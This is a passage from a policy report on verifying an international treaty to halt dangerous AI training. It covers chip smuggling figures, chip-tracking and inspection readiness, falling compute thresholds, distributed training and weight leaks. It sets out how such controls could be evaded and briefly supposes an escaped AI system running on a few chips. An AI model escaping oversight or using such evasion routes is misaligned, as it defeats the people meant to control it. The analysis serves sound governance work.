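Smugglers have already moved many more chips than that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. This was about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's computing power. The estimate combines evidence about chips leaving legal supply chains and about sellers inside China. It is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

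Public allegations of diversion counted by Epoch AI alone cover nearly 300,000 chips, though prosecutors have yet to prove most of them. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through another company. Press reports also suggest that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Trade records provide further evidence. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

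Smuggling would be somewhat harder under a treaty than this record suggests, because Chinese law does not forbid people to sell the smuggled chips, whereas a China that had signed the treaty would be looking for them too. But a government running a secret project could protect its smugglers, and it would not need enormous shipments. One seller said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days.

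### From a sale to a supervised job

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list the measures that governments would need for a halt and grade how ready each one is. "High" means that no technological obstacle remains, "medium" that the measure needs significant further work, and "low" that it lacks even a working prototype. These are their grades for the main steps in supervising chips:

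| Step | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Track sales and shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Make chips report their own location | Low |
| Move chips into declared data centres | Medium |
| Inspect the data centres, occasionally or continuously | High |
| Monitor or restrict computing from outside the chips | High |
| Monitor or restrict computing through the chips or their software | Low |

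Governments could therefore start collecting sales records and inspecting known sites now. Moving chips into declared data centres requires construction and legal powers more than new science.

The grade for location reports already looks out of date. In one method, a computer at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer proves little, because the network may be busy. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, mentions a demonstration of this kind of check on H100 chips.

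The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), its representatives told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could do the tracking. Foster, who cosponsors the bill, has nothing from them in writing. Even if the bill passes, being able to locate a chip will not mean being able to stop it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch.

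Checking what the chips compute is the least developed step. The "high" grade for outside controls covers fairly crude measures, such as switching chips off or limiting the connections between them. Scher describes research on verifying the work itself as still at an early stage, and discusses three approaches:

- The chip reports what it is doing. This would give the most detail, but the chip's owner may be a government with the skills to tamper with it.
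- Inspectors restrict the connections between groups of chips. Training requires the groups to exchange large amounts of data, whereas separate copies of a finished model hardly need to communicate.
- The operator declares every job, and inspectors repeat a random sample to see whether the results match.

Inspectors can detect falsified work by repeating a small random sample of the work an operator declares. If the operator has falsified 300 pieces and inspectors repeat a random 1% of all declared pieces, they have a 95% chance of repeating at least one false piece (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But they also need to know that the operator has declared all its work, and they cannot learn this from a sample of declared work.

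Barnett and colleagues also consider a pause in making new AI chips, which would be easier to verify because satellite images and electricity use can show whether a factory is running. They cite forecasts that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so an early pause could prevent most of that growth. The pause would not affect the chips that companies already have, which become more useful as training methods improve.

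### Sixteen chips and a falling limit

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI use this problem to argue against relying on a ban on new data centres. According to figures they cite from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, training OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000, while training an equivalent model now costs about $73.

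This is nearly a 600-fold fall, or about 2.5-fold a year over seven years. Part of it came from cheaper and faster chips, so methods alone probably improved more slowly for this small model. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold yearly fall from better methods alone. The true rate matters a great deal to a treaty. For example, the draft lets anyone keep sixteen chips outside supervision, and what those chips can train depends on how fast methods improve.

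Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and that the training run uses 40% of that speed:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 5 years

Scher and colleagues arrive at two years for sixteen H100s because they assume 50% use and less precise arithmetic, which the chips can do twice as fast. On either assumption, a threefold yearly improvement in methods soon makes the wait much shorter:

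| Years after the treaty starts | Computing needed for the same ability | Time at 40% use | Time on Scher and colleagues' assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 20 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 7 months | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |

Someone who waited two years before starting would finish about two and a half years earlier than someone who started immediately and kept using the old methods. Even if methods improved only twofold a year, a run started after two years would take just 15 months.

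The treaty's limits would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep the same ability out of reach. If officials revised them annually, a training run just below the limit would be three times as effective by the end of the year as they had intended. To keep that increase below twofold, they would have to revise the limits about every seven and a half months. After a little more than four years, the ban would have to start at 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no reports.

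The limit on chips would also have to fall, because after about two and a half years one H100 could do what sixteen could do at the start. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

The draft's procedure may be too slow for this. The head of the treaty's technical staff could lower a limit immediately in an urgent case, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree. Without breaking any rule, either could let the treaty weaken by refusing to approve the next reduction.

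### Why MIRI would restrict research

The times in the table would stay at five years and two years if nobody found better training methods. MIRI wants to restrict research for this reason, and also because progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. This one invention equaled nearly two years of average progress, and regular revisions would not have prepared officials for it.

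Few people do this work at the highest level. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations that do similar research. They could also stop funding and publishing the forbidden work, which would discourage researchers who want to obey the law and have normal careers.

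A partly effective ban would still help. If it halved the pace of improvement, the ninefold gain that now takes two years would take four. But the ban would be harder to check than the limits on chips, and Scher calls it one of the plan's weak points. A few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a completely different kind of AI without being noticed. Tracking people will also become less effective as AI models do more of the research. Barnett and colleagues suggest that developers could write rules forbidding their models to help with the research, but this would not work for models whose users had removed those rules.

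### Spreading the work over many sites

A developer could also try to train one model on many small clusters. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a hundred sites with sixteen H100s each together have enough computing power to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. The draft treaty would count them as one cluster if they worked together, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were working together.

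For now, communication between sites is a serious obstacle. In the usual method, each group of chips learns from different examples, and the groups combine their changes to the model after every step. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights and each exchange involves 2 bytes per weight, or 200 gigabytes. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, one exchange takes about 27 minutes, so 100,000 exchanges take about five years. If a better method let the sites exchange changes only once every 100 steps, the total communication time would fall to about 19 days.

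These figures leave out many practical difficulties, but they explain why the draft would restrict research into distributed training. Better distributed training would make small sites more useful. It would also weaken one way of checking large sites, because limits on connections prevent training only as long as it needs fast connections. Scher treats the effect of better distributed training on those limits as an open question.

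### Models that people can already run

Supervising inference is even harder because it needs so little hardware. An H100 commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen have 1.28 terabytes, enough to hold a model with a terabyte of weights. Nobody has to register a cluster of that size. It could not serve millions of customers, but a criminal group or an escaped system might need only a few copies of the model.

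A limit set in H100-equivalents also restricts inference less over time. Scher and colleagues count operations per second because that matters most for training, but running agents also depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. The same number of H100-equivalents could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before.

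No treaty can control models whose weights are already public, which include many of those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The draft treaty separately limits further training to 10²³ FLOP to prevent large improvements to these models. But sixteen H100s could reach that limit in about 73 days, so it would be much easier to break in secret than the ban on training a large new model.

Governments need no new technology to ban the publication of more model weights, and Barnett and colleagues grade this measure as highly ready. A ban would protect against future models only if it came before somebody published a dangerous one. Models that run only on approved chips, or that nobody can retrain for a harmful purpose, might reduce the damage from a leak, but Barnett and colleagues give both ideas their lowest grade for readiness.

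### What nuclear inspectors can see and count

MIRI's researchers often cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities, and Scher and colleagues quote its figures of over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Large data centres, like nuclear plants, are easy to see from outside, but it is harder to tell what they are being used for. Enriched uranium is physically different from natural uranium, so a sample can reveal what a plant has made. But a chip used for a banned training run looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Electricity use, heat and network traffic offer only clues, so the draft relies on inspectors inside the building.

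The other difference is that a model's weights can be copied. When somebody steals uranium or chips, less remains, so a careful inventory can reveal the loss. This is why nuclear-style accounting suits chips. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Seals, which can show that nobody has opened a container of uranium, cannot show how many copies of a disk's contents exist elsewhere.
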